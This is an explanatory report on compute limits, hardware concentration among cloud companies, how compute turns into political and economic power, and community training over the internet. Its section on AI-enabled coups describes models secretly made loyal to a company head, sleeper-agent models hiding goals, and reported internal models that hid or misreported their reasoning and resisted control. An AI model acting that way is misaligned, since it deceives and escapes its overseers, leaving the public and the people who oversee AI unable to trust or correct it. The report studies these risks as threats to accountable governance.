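# Compute Limits, Decentralised and Public AI, and the Concentration of Power

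## What are compute limits, and what counts as decentralised or public AI?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the hardware that supplies it. A compute limit is a rule that restricts how much compute someone may have or use. The United States already restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Researchers have proposed far stricter limits, mostly to prevent a future model from causing a catastrophe.

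Such rules also change who holds power over the technology, and could either weaken or strengthen the leading companies. Suppose a government bans training runs above a certain size. Only a handful of companies can afford runs that large, so the ban would restrict them and hardly affect a university or a volunteer project. Now suppose the government instead requires a licence for those runs, and developers must pass a security inspection and pay for audits to get one. The same handful of companies may be the only ones to qualify, in which case they alone would have the legal right to train at that scale.

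### Training, inference and the units of compute

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets the weights. The developer shows the model enormous quantities of text or images, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. Pre-training, the stage that uses the most computing power, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Post-training, which uses less computing power, then refines the model for its intended uses. Inference means running the finished model, which happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question.

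Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) likens the total to a stock and the speed to a flow. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, assumed that Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip with a peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second, reaches 30% of that speed in a real training run. At that rate, one H100 would take about 2,100 years to perform the estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP needed to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and 10,000 H100s would take about eleven weeks. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mix of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total speed.

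A limit in FLOP restricts the size of a training run, whatever hardware is used, while a limit in FLOP per second or number of chips restricts the hardware someone may own or connect. Under the second kind of limit, a developer could still complete a large training run by using a small cluster for a long time.

A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training took, but popular models give so many answers that inference uses most AI hardware overall. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference makes up 90% of the workload. Newer "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need even more compute for inference. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviewed the existing legal thresholds, found that they all impose duties based on training compute, not inference. A company that had reached a training limit could therefore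 use the rest of its machines to serve customers and keep much of the advantage of owning them.

### Why hardware can be governed

Compute governance means steering AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting hardware. Sastry and colleagues set out the standard version of the idea in February 2024, starting from how compute differs from the other two inputs AI needs, data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are information, as are the weights of a finished model, and anyone can easily copy information once it is out. In 2023 Meta restricted the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, but about a week later a leaked copy was publicly available on a file-sharing network (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, *Democratising AI*, 2023). A chip, by contrast, is a physical object, and while one party is using its capacity, nobody else can.

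From this Sastry and colleagues drew four properties that make compute governable:

- **Detectable.** A large training cluster holds tens of thousands of chips, draws as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes and needs an industrial building with heavy cooling.
- **Excludable.** Whoever possesses the chips, often a cloud company that rents them out, can refuse a user or cut one off.
- **Quantifiable.** An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and networking. Nobody can measure the talent of a research team in that way.
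- **Made by a concentrated supply chain.** One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

The supply chain is still concentrated. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the same dependence on TSMC and ASML, and adds that only three firms produce the high-speed memory that AI chips require.

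The other properties are less secure because they depend on how developers currently train models. Better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given level of performance, so a capability that once required a giant data centre can later fit into a small one that is harder to find. Sastry and colleagues accepted this but argued that the best models at any given time would still need the most hardware, as long as larger training runs keep producing better results. If they are right, hardware controls can affect the leading developers for a long time. Preventing everyone from obtaining a particular capability is much harder, and becomes harder each year as the compute it requires falls.

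Several of the nineteen authors who made this case worked at OpenAI, which might gain from rules that burden its rivals. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by four of the group (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues), calls suspicion about this healthy and describes compute governance as a "double-edged sword". The same concentration that makes the supply chain suit a regulator already lets a few firms, and the governments with authority over them, cut everyone else off.

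### Thresholds, caps, access controls and chip mechanisms

People use "compute limit" for at least four instruments, and they place decisions in different hands.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, above which developers must assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Act does not limit how large a model they can train. Training compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and the data centre's operator may be able to confirm it. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advised against using it alone because it doesn't reflect how a model spreads or what people do with it.

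A compute cap is an amount of compute that a developer may not exceed. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish caps from other thresholds in their comparison of proposed international agreements. An activity is prohibited above a "strict" threshold, while above a "regulated" one it needs a licence or monitoring. The strict thresholds vary a thousandfold, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Licensing can also act as a cap, because it imposes duties on developers who obtain a licence but prohibits the activity for those who fail to get one. This is how the rule in the opening example could protect the companies it was meant to restrain.

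Access controls govern who may buy or rent chips, and they need not include any rule about training runs. The American export restrictions of October 2022 barred sales of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organisations. Cloud rental needs a separate rule. The usual proposal is a "know your customer" duty, borrowed from banking, which would require providers to identify anyone renting large amounts of compute. Because access controls sort users by nationality or identity, they stop harmless work along with dangerous work.

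Mechanisms built into chips would enforce a rule through the hardware. A chip might stop working when its licence expires, or count its operations and report them. Most of these mechanisms do not yet exist in a form a regulator could trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) graded twenty mechanisms by readiness and rated cloud billing records as usable now. Secure metering on the chip still needs research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to become common.

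The term "compute caps" adds to the confusion, because Sastry and colleagues use it for a restriction on networking. Under their proposal, a chip could exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips, too few for a large training run. A legislature could enact a cap in the ordinary sense without changing any chips, but it would then need another way to check compliance. Ansari points out that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report themselves.

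With a compute threshold, the developer still decides whether to train. An export control gives that decision to the exporting government, and a remote licence gives it to whoever holds the cryptographic key.

### Open, decentralised, public and democratically governed

Critics of concentrated AI also group together four things, though a project can have any one of them without the others. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. Decentralised training pools machines from many contributors. Public compute is hardware that a public body provides to researchers, small firms or public projects. With a publicly governed model, an accountable public body or process decides what the model is for, how it is trained and who may use it.

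In February 2026, the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba released its open Qwen3.5 models, some of them small enough to run on local machines. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats the release as a sign that useful models are no longer available only to those with powerful hardware, but notes that the infrastructure for advanced training is still becoming more concentrated. Someone who downloads such a model can alter it without fear of losing access, but the company chose how to build it and will decide whether to release the next one. For-profit companies develop most large generative models, including open ones, which is why *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) calls even open-source models "currently undemocratic".

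Decentralisation concerns the hardware. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes between the two kinds of training in its title. In distributed training, one organisation runs a single job across several distant data centres. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, and the method appeals to large companies because a single site can't easily supply enough electricity. In decentralised training, the machines belong to many parties. The start-up Prime Intellect organised an early example, INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion weights trained on chips on different continents over ordinary internet connections. Both approaches use the same recent methods to let machines exchange updates less often.

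Full decentralisation would also remove the coordinator. Kryś and colleagues write that some central control usually remains, in a single server that combines everyone's updates or an organisation that assigns the work and monitors the machines. When they wrote, no training system had removed it entirely. INTELLECT-1 used scattered hardware, but a company that had raised about $20 million from investors was in charge of the project.

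The two methods also differ in their likely political effects. Kryś and colleagues expect distributed training to reinforce the dominance of the leading companies, because it lets them grow past the power supply of any one place, whereas decentralised training might counter that dominance. Bengio and colleagues discuss "distributed compute" and decentralised training together and conclude that many projects now depend less on large central facilities, which benefits developers with fewer resources. That conclusion is reasonable for decentralised training, but it doesn't fit distributed training well when one company owns all five data centres involved.

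Models built on public hardware are not necessarily public. The American NAIRR, the British AIRR and the European EuroHPC programmes all provide computing time at public expense, and a start-up or laboratory that receives it may build a model in which the public has no say. Sastry and colleagues also warn that governments may reinforce the power of the largest cloud providers by buying credits from them, which is quicker than building their own machines.

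BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, comes closer to what many people picture. The French government funded it, the company Hugging Face coordinated the work, and over 1,000 volunteers around the world took part over about a year. Seger and colleagues cite it as an example of democratising AI development, which they distinguish from democratising its use, profits and governance. The volunteers were self-selected developers, though, and nobody had elected them to represent the people the model might affect.

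Democratic governance can lead to less openness. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for drug discovery that could also be used to design toxins. After deliberating, the public might well decide to let only a few licensed users operate it and to share the resulting medicines widely. That system would be closed and centralised, but more democratic than one a company released to everybody on its own initiative. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) reaches the compatible conclusion that open release does less to spread influence over governance than to advance any of the other three aims.

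*Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), a report by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen for the Decentralization Research Center, found that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist in every other part of the industry. Compute limits would apply in the same two areas that remain concentrated. The report drew on 36 interviews and nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. Its interviewees build or study such alternatives, so it is better evidence that the systems run than that they can compete.

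### Companies, a government or an international body

Concentration of power means that a few people, firms or governments gain control over others in ways that existing checks cannot correct. With AI, power could concentrate in three places, and a compute limit that reduces it in one may increase it in another.

Companies are the most visible holders of concentrated power over AI. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the market for rented compute. Sastry and colleagues observed in 2024 that most major developers of large models either belonged to one of these "hyperscalers" or had a compute partnership with one. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) argues that a small number of private firms are in effect writing the rules of a new political order without input from citizens.

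Power could also become concentrated in a single government. A state that licenses large training runs, or can switch chips off remotely, decides who may develop advanced AI within its borders. A state that controls the chip supply chain can decide this for other countries too. Sastry and colleagues note that centralised power has often been used to suppress dissent and entrench inequality. They add that companies may try to capture the regulator, which would let them use rules meant to limit private power to protect their own.

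An international body might hold authority that people would not trust to a company or a single state. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches several arrangements: national rules tied to compute, an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a partnership of allied governments and companies under American leadership. These would distribute power very differently. The partnership would join leading firms to one bloc of states, and the treaty behind the chip proposal allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest.

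Sharing control among many parties does not solve the problem either. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that would begin a very large training run only after several parties, such as governments and independent auditors, had each signed a cryptographic approval. This would prevent any party from proceeding alone, but it would also let any party whose approval was required block all the others.

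## How does control of computing power become power over others?

An American company can currently buy as many AI chips as it can find, pay for and supply with electricity. A compute limit would change that, and its effect on the balance of power depends on who has the hardware now and what they can do with it.

### Who owns the hardware, and who uses it

The research group Epoch AI, which tracks purchases of AI chips, estimated that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The exact percentage is uncertain because the data miss some chips and compare the rest by peak speed. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* Epoch AI thinks the most important of the remaining owners are probably smaller cloud companies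 that specialise in AI, such as CoreWeave.

Chip design is concentrated, like chip manufacturing, which TSMC dominates. Google designs the processors that provide about three quarters of its compute, but the other four companies rely mainly on Nvidia. Nvidia in turn depends on four or five large customers, which provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to company disclosures that Epoch AI used for its estimates. A newcomer competing with Microsoft or Amazon may therefore have to buy chips from a supplier whose largest customers are the newcomer's rivals.

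China has its own chip designer in Huawei, but much less hardware. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate how much power Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia could supply to AI chips. They combined this with sales data to estimate the site's capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is roughly 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, with a range of about 3% to 12%. Of the other Chinese sites they examined, only two seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

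Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia, partly because of American export controls. High-speed memory is especially scarce. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute that five leading developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025.

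| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main source of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented from several cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mostly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its parent company |
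| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own data centres |

These estimates add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's working total at around 16 million at the time, so the five developers used about 38% of it. If new chips took longer to install than Epoch AI assumed, the total falls to about 12 million and the share rises to half. The rest probably ran less prominent language models, image generators, scientific models and the recommender systems that select what people see on social media.

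Control over a rented chip is split between the renter and the provider. When Anthropic rents chips from Amazon or Google, it decides what they compute, but the provider, which also competes with Anthropic, decides whether to renew the contract.

### From chips to power

The most direct route is through training. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and a developer with the best model can offer customers and governments something they can't get elsewhere. The lead may be temporary, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes ways to make it last. For example, a leading company or country could file patents on an unprecedented scale, or use its influence to shape national and international regulation before the lead ends.

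An organisation with a good model can use it as a workforce by running many copies at once. The number of copies is roughly the compute available for inference divided by the compute each copy needs. Suppose one H100-equivalent can run ten copies. Half of OpenAI's 2025 fleet, about 870,000 H100-equivalents, could then run 8.7 million copies, while a university with 500 H100-equivalents could run 5,000. Ten is an invented figure, and the real one depends on the model's size and how fast it works. But if both organisations run the same model, OpenAI can run about 1,700 times as many copies whatever the figure is. Downloading an open-weight model doesn't close this gap, because the university still lacks the compute to run millions of copies.

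Some of these workers can do AI research. Epoch AI estimated from reported figures that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between serving customers and research and development in 2025. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than the final training runs that produced finished models. More compute lets a laboratory test more ideas at once, and models that can design and run experiments let it do so with fewer people. Better methods then produce a stronger model from the same hardware, and that model can help with the next round of research.

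Developers spend much of what customers pay for inference on more compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI reported that the company agreed to rent all of one xAI data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year. In November it raised $81.3 billion in a public share sale, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Epoch AI thinks buying by Anthropic and OpenAI is the most likely cause of a rise of about 30% in the hourly price of AI chips. Universities that rent chips have to pay market prices too.

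A company also gains power over customers who build their work around its model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that people may one day be unable to take part in society without AI systems, while a handful of companies control access to them. A supplier in that position could raise its prices, change what the model will do or cut a customer off.

Governments can become dependent in the same way. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) observes that AI increases what a state can do but leaves its rulers reliant on whoever provides the AI. If a ministry replaces its clerks with a rented model, the supplier can stop the ministry's work overnight. Unlike other customers, a government can compel the supplier by law or take over its data centres. But it would have to keep functioning in the meantime, and might not have the staff to run them.

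### When rulers no longer need other people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could allow a small group, or even one person, to seize control of a state. They note that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders, and a large workforce to keep the economy going. Any of these people can obstruct a ruler by refusing to cooperate. If AI systems could do their work, a refusal would matter much less, and strikes and civil disobedience might fail.

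The argument concerns future AI systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. Davidson and colleagues think that the people most likely to misuse these systems would be the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that such misuse could happen even in an established democracy.

A head of state might openly insist that military robots put his or her commands first, despite the legal limits on the office. Armed forces would normally be cautious about deploying such robots, but competition with other countries could push them to do so before adequate safeguards exist.

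The head of an AI company would be more likely to work in secret. After replacing most of the research staff with AI, he or she could tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him or her. Those models would build the same loyalty into their successors, and the armed forces might eventually adopt one of these models. Researchers have created "sleeper agents", demonstration models that hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it. Military testers might fail to detect the loyalty, particularly if the company's technology was far ahead of their own.

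Control of compute gives the most power when one project has AI that nobody else can match. With enough chips to run millions of copies of it, the project's leaders could use them to plan, hack and develop weapons faster than any opponent, without relying on human staff who might report them. They might not have to defeat a whole army, because some past coups succeeded with a few battalions after the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Davidson and colleagues expect rising development costs to make exclusive access to such AI more likely. A government could also make it more likely by merging the leading projects into one.

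Leading developers already have stronger models than the public does. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and said many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. The article also reports that an Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Staff were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

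The anonymous sources were worried about safety, not about coups. But keeping the best models internal would create the exclusive access Davidson and colleagues warn about. The public might still get products for particular fields, while a few people inside each company decided who could use the full model. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back.

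Company structure determines who those few people are. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) examines Anthropic's filing for its share sale, under which a single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds that share. The share carries no right to profits, and Anthropic can't dilute its vote by issuing more stock, so the founders could give away nearly all their other shares and still have the controlling vote. Public shareholders generally can't affect the outcome of any vote. Amazon and Google hold shares that carry no votes except where the law requires them.

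These rules also limit the founders' control. A separate trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the head of a national security think tank. No founder can use the founders' share alone, because its vote follows that of the public shareholders unless most of the founders agree on how to use it. Still, all these checks are inside the company, and ordinary voters choose neither the founders nor the trustees.

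### Would exclusive control last, and would it be enough?

Exclusive access is hard to keep because rivals tend to catch up quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January. Someone plotting to seize power might lose the advantage before they could use it, and defenders could use similar AI to protect their own systems. However, if companies keep their strongest models internal, comparing released models understates the gap. Four months could also be long enough if the leader's AI was speeding up its own research.

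A plotter would also have to trust the AI. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models were difficult or impossible to control in tests, and some hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Such systems might disobey a leader who used them to replace soldiers. This makes a successful human coup less likely, but a failed attempt could leave the AI in control of the weapons.

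Coups may also be the wrong focus. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites political science research showing that democracies now decline more often through leaders gradually extending their own powers than through coups. Digital surveillance and control of information help those leaders suppress opposition. Davidson and colleagues accept that AI could assist this slower process too. Doing so probably wouldn't require the world's best model, because a government could watch its citizens with ordinary models if it had enough chips to run them and access to people's data.

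A more basic objection is that an unequal distribution of compute doesn't by itself lead to disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it would fail. The ownership figures don't establish either point, because they show only that a few companies could refuse hardware to others. Courts, elections or competitors might still stop a company that abused its position.

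Competition between AI developers is a weaker check on power when they depend on the same suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent hardware from Amazon and Google. If those two suppliers acted together, or if the American government gave them orders, they could put pressure on both developers at once. Some governments guard against coups by dividing military power among several forces, but *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that dividing control of computing would help only if no single coalition could disable every means of recovery.

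### What a limit on hardware could reach

A rule about the size of a training run would affect these routes differently from a rule about how much hardware someone may use.

| Route to power | What it mainly needs | Cap on each training run | Limit on hardware used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better models | Training compute, good methods and data | Slows progress at the top | Slows it, but allows longer runs |
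| More AI workers | Inference compute | Affects their ability, not their number | Restricts their number |
| Faster AI research | Many experiments, plus inference for AI researchers | Leaves smaller experiments alone | Restricts both |
| Revenue | Inference compute and customers | Leaves sales of existing models alone | Restricts how many customers a company can serve |
| Dependence on a supplier | Inference compute, contracts and the cost of switching | Little direct effect | Restricts new business but leaves existing contracts |

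A training cap would apply to a small part of a leading developer's computing. In 2025, half of OpenAI's compute went to serving customers. If the rest was divided as it was in 2024, most of it went to experiments, and final training runs took less than a quarter of the total. But those runs determine how capable every copy of the model is, so a cap would do more to prevent a new and much stronger model than to reduce the power that comes from running existing ones.

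A limit on hardware could reach that power, depending on its wording. If regulators counted only the chips a company owns, they would miss OpenAI and Anthropic almost entirely. They would also have to decide how to treat chips that aren't used for frontier models. Outside estimates cited by Epoch AI suggest that about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025 ran recommender systems. Those systems give Meta influence over what people read and watch, and a cap on frontier training wouldn't limit them.

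Other sources of power depend much less on chips. Google and Meta can offer a new model to their existing users, while a public project has to find its own. Companies also compete for a small number of researchers. Epoch AI mentions that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, offered enormous pay and hand-delivered soup to some he hoped to hire. A limit on compute might make these researchers more valuable, since their ideas would be one of the few remaining ways to improve a model.

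Private data gives its holder a similar advantage, which may persist even if the data is published. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that even information available to everyone can contribute to the concentration of power. One likely reason is that the companies with the most compute can make the most use of public data. A hardware limit could reduce that advantage, but not the one a company gets from data it keeps private.

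A cap on chips would have even less effect on government contracts and company control. An army that had built its drones and communications around one company's models would still depend on that company after the cap took effect. If the cap halved Anthropic's hardware, the founders' share would still carry 50.1% of the vote.

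## What can communities train by pooling computers over the internet?

Most people who want an alternative to the large AI companies will never own a data centre, but they can combine their chips over the internet, and several projects have tried this. The largest known such run produced a model with 72 billion parameters, or weights. On standard tests it does about as well as a model Meta released in 2023. Training it took roughly a thousandth of the compute used for the largest company models of 2025.

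### Why ordinary training needs fast links

The simplest way to split a training run across machines is to give each one a full copy of the model and a different portion of the text. Each machine calculates a set of proposed changes to the model's parameters, called a gradient, that would reduce the errors on its portion. The machines then average their gradients and apply the same update, so that all the copies stay identical. A large run repeats this process hundreds of thousands of times.

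A gradient contains one number for each parameter, so it is as big as the model. At 16 bits per number, the gradient for a model with 72 billion parameters is 144 gigabytes. Sending it once at 100 megabits per second, a reasonable home connection, takes more than three hours. Links inside a data centre are thousands of times faster and can send it in a few seconds. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second would take about eight days per update and about 5,000 years for the whole run.

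Ordinary training also stops whenever one machine fails, because the others have to wait for it. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's largest Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta could swap in a spare chip and restart from the last saved copy. Volunteers switch their computers off without warning, so a pooled run has to keep going when machines drop out.

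### Training with fewer exchanges

Most pooled runs build on DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It lets each site train alone for a while before the sites compare results. One round works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own text for H steps without contacting the others. Site m finishes with slightly different parameters, θₘ.
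3. Each site sends the difference, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The system averages the differences from all M sites: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. An "outer optimiser" uses Δ to update the shared model, and every site begins the next round from the result.

Suppose one parameter starts at 0.50, and two sites move it to 0.44 and 0.48. The differences are 0.06 and 0.02, which average 0.04. The simplest outer optimiser subtracts that average, which gives 0.46, the midpoint of the two copies. DiLoCo's optimiser also carries over some movement from earlier rounds, so a parameter that keeps moving in one direction goes further. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, reports that this produces a much better model than plain averaging.

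If H is 500, the sites exchange updates once every 500 steps instead of after every step, as in ordinary training. Their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which makes learning less efficient. Epoch AI describes this loss of efficiency as small at 500 steps, but it grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a third. If that pattern held, a run with 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a centralised one to reach the same quality.

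Compression reduces the size of each exchange. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used SparseLoCo, a successor to DiLoCo that sends only the largest changes. It divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest changes in each block. Each of these takes 2 bits for its rounded value and 12 bits for its position, so a block takes 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 changes at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. Each site stores what it leaves out and adds most of it to the next round's changes, so small but persistent changes eventually get sent.

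The compressed update is about 73 times smaller than the same update in 16-bit numbers, at about 2 gigabytes instead of 144. Sending it at 100 megabits per second takes just over two and a half minutes. In this run H was 30, so each site sent one update every 30 steps.

These methods still require each participant to hold the whole model. Lidin and colleagues expected every participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which excludes almost all home computers. Pluralis Research, a start-up, avoids this requirement by splitting the model. A language model processes text through a series of layers. Pluralis divided these layers into seven stages and assigned each machine to one stage. Text passes through one machine per stage, and corrections to the model come back along the same route.

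With this design, the machines have to exchange data constantly. One stage's output for a single passage is about 671 megabits, which takes over three seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second connection. Pluralis restricted the form of these outputs so that each stage can compress them about a hundredfold and the next can still reconstruct them exactly. In the background, machines working on the same stage also average 5% of their parameters every 20 steps to keep their copies similar.

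### What pooled runs have produced

| Run | Completed | Parameters | Tokens of text | Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware in use at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s in 14 servers |
| Covenant-72B | By March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 participants per round, with at least eight B200s each |
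| Pluralis-8B | June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | About 60 contributors' machines, plus the company's own |

The compute figure for Covenant-72B uses the standard estimate of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word).

INTELLECT-1 showed that DiLoCo could work across continents. Its servers alternated between about 38 minutes of training and about 8 minutes of exchanging updates, so they spent 82% of the time training. The model was weak. It scored 32.7% on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on which guessing earns 25%. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, which had fewer parameters but was trained on twice as much text, scored 41.7%.

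Covenant-72B was seven times larger and spent less time waiting. Each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of exchanging updates, so 94.5% of the time went to training. The connections were probably several times faster than Lidin and colleagues state, as one would expect of data-centre machines. They give maximum speeds of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but at those speeds a participant would need more than two minutes to upload its own update and about ten to download everyone else's.

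Lidin and colleagues ran the same tests on Covenant-72B and on two centrally trained models of similar size. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | K2 (65 billion) | Llama 2 (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 32.7 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 44.8 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 70.3 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
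| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous pronouns) | 63.3 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B's results are respectable given that Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as much text. The models also differed in data quality and other training choices, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate any loss in performance from training over the internet. After further training for conversation, Covenant-72B solved 63.9% of a set of mathematical word problems, well below the 79.0% solved by K2's chat version.

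All of these are old standards. A community that only wants a capable model can download a much better one from a company. Training its own lets it choose the data and design, and be able to make another model if companies stop releasing theirs.

Pluralis-8B came closer to the popular idea of volunteers joining with their own machines. Over its 40-day training run, 330 contributed machines took part. Contributors needed a 200-megabit connection and a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, and all but one of the permitted card types were consumer or workstation models. But half the machines had more than 500 gigabytes of main memory, far more than a normal home computer, so many were probably servers.

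The run continued even though machines kept leaving, 607 times in all. When a large group left at once, the model's error rate recovered within a few thousand steps. Avraham and colleagues found that the run learned at nearly the same rate as a centralised one that used the same compression. This is good evidence that the system coped with unreliable machines, but because both runs used compression, it does not show how much compression reduced quality.

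The pooled machines had little total computing power. Their combined peak speed equaled that of about 40 H100s, and they processed text at 63% of the efficiency of a central cluster, so about 25 H100s in one building could have done the same work in the same time.

Communities can also improve an existing model, which is easier to spread across many computers than pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to the best answers. The machines generating the attempts can use a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they do not have to wait for each update. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines to improve QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba. Epoch AI notes that the start-up ran its next, larger project, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

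### Could pooled training reach the frontier?

Epoch AI thinks much larger training runs over the internet are technically feasible. INTELLECT-1 used only two simple ways of saving bandwidth, and heavier compression would have allowed a model eight times larger. A larger model also needs more text, so training compute rises with roughly the square of model size, and such a run could use 64 times as much compute. Exchanging some parameters while training continues could allow another fourfold increase.

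Together, those two steps would bring INTELLECT-1 to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, only about a thirtieth of the compute Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4, xAI's leading model of 2025. The rest would have to come from other techniques, some of which nobody has tested together or at scale. Covenant-72B has since shown that much heavier compression works on a large model, which supports Epoch AI's optimism about bandwidth.

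Gathering enough hardware is the bigger problem. The largest active network Epoch AI found at the end of 2025 was Templar, which Covenant AI was using to train its model. Templar was about 300 times slower than a leading company's data centre. The compute used in decentralised runs had grown some 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the compute used in frontier training was growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up around 2031.

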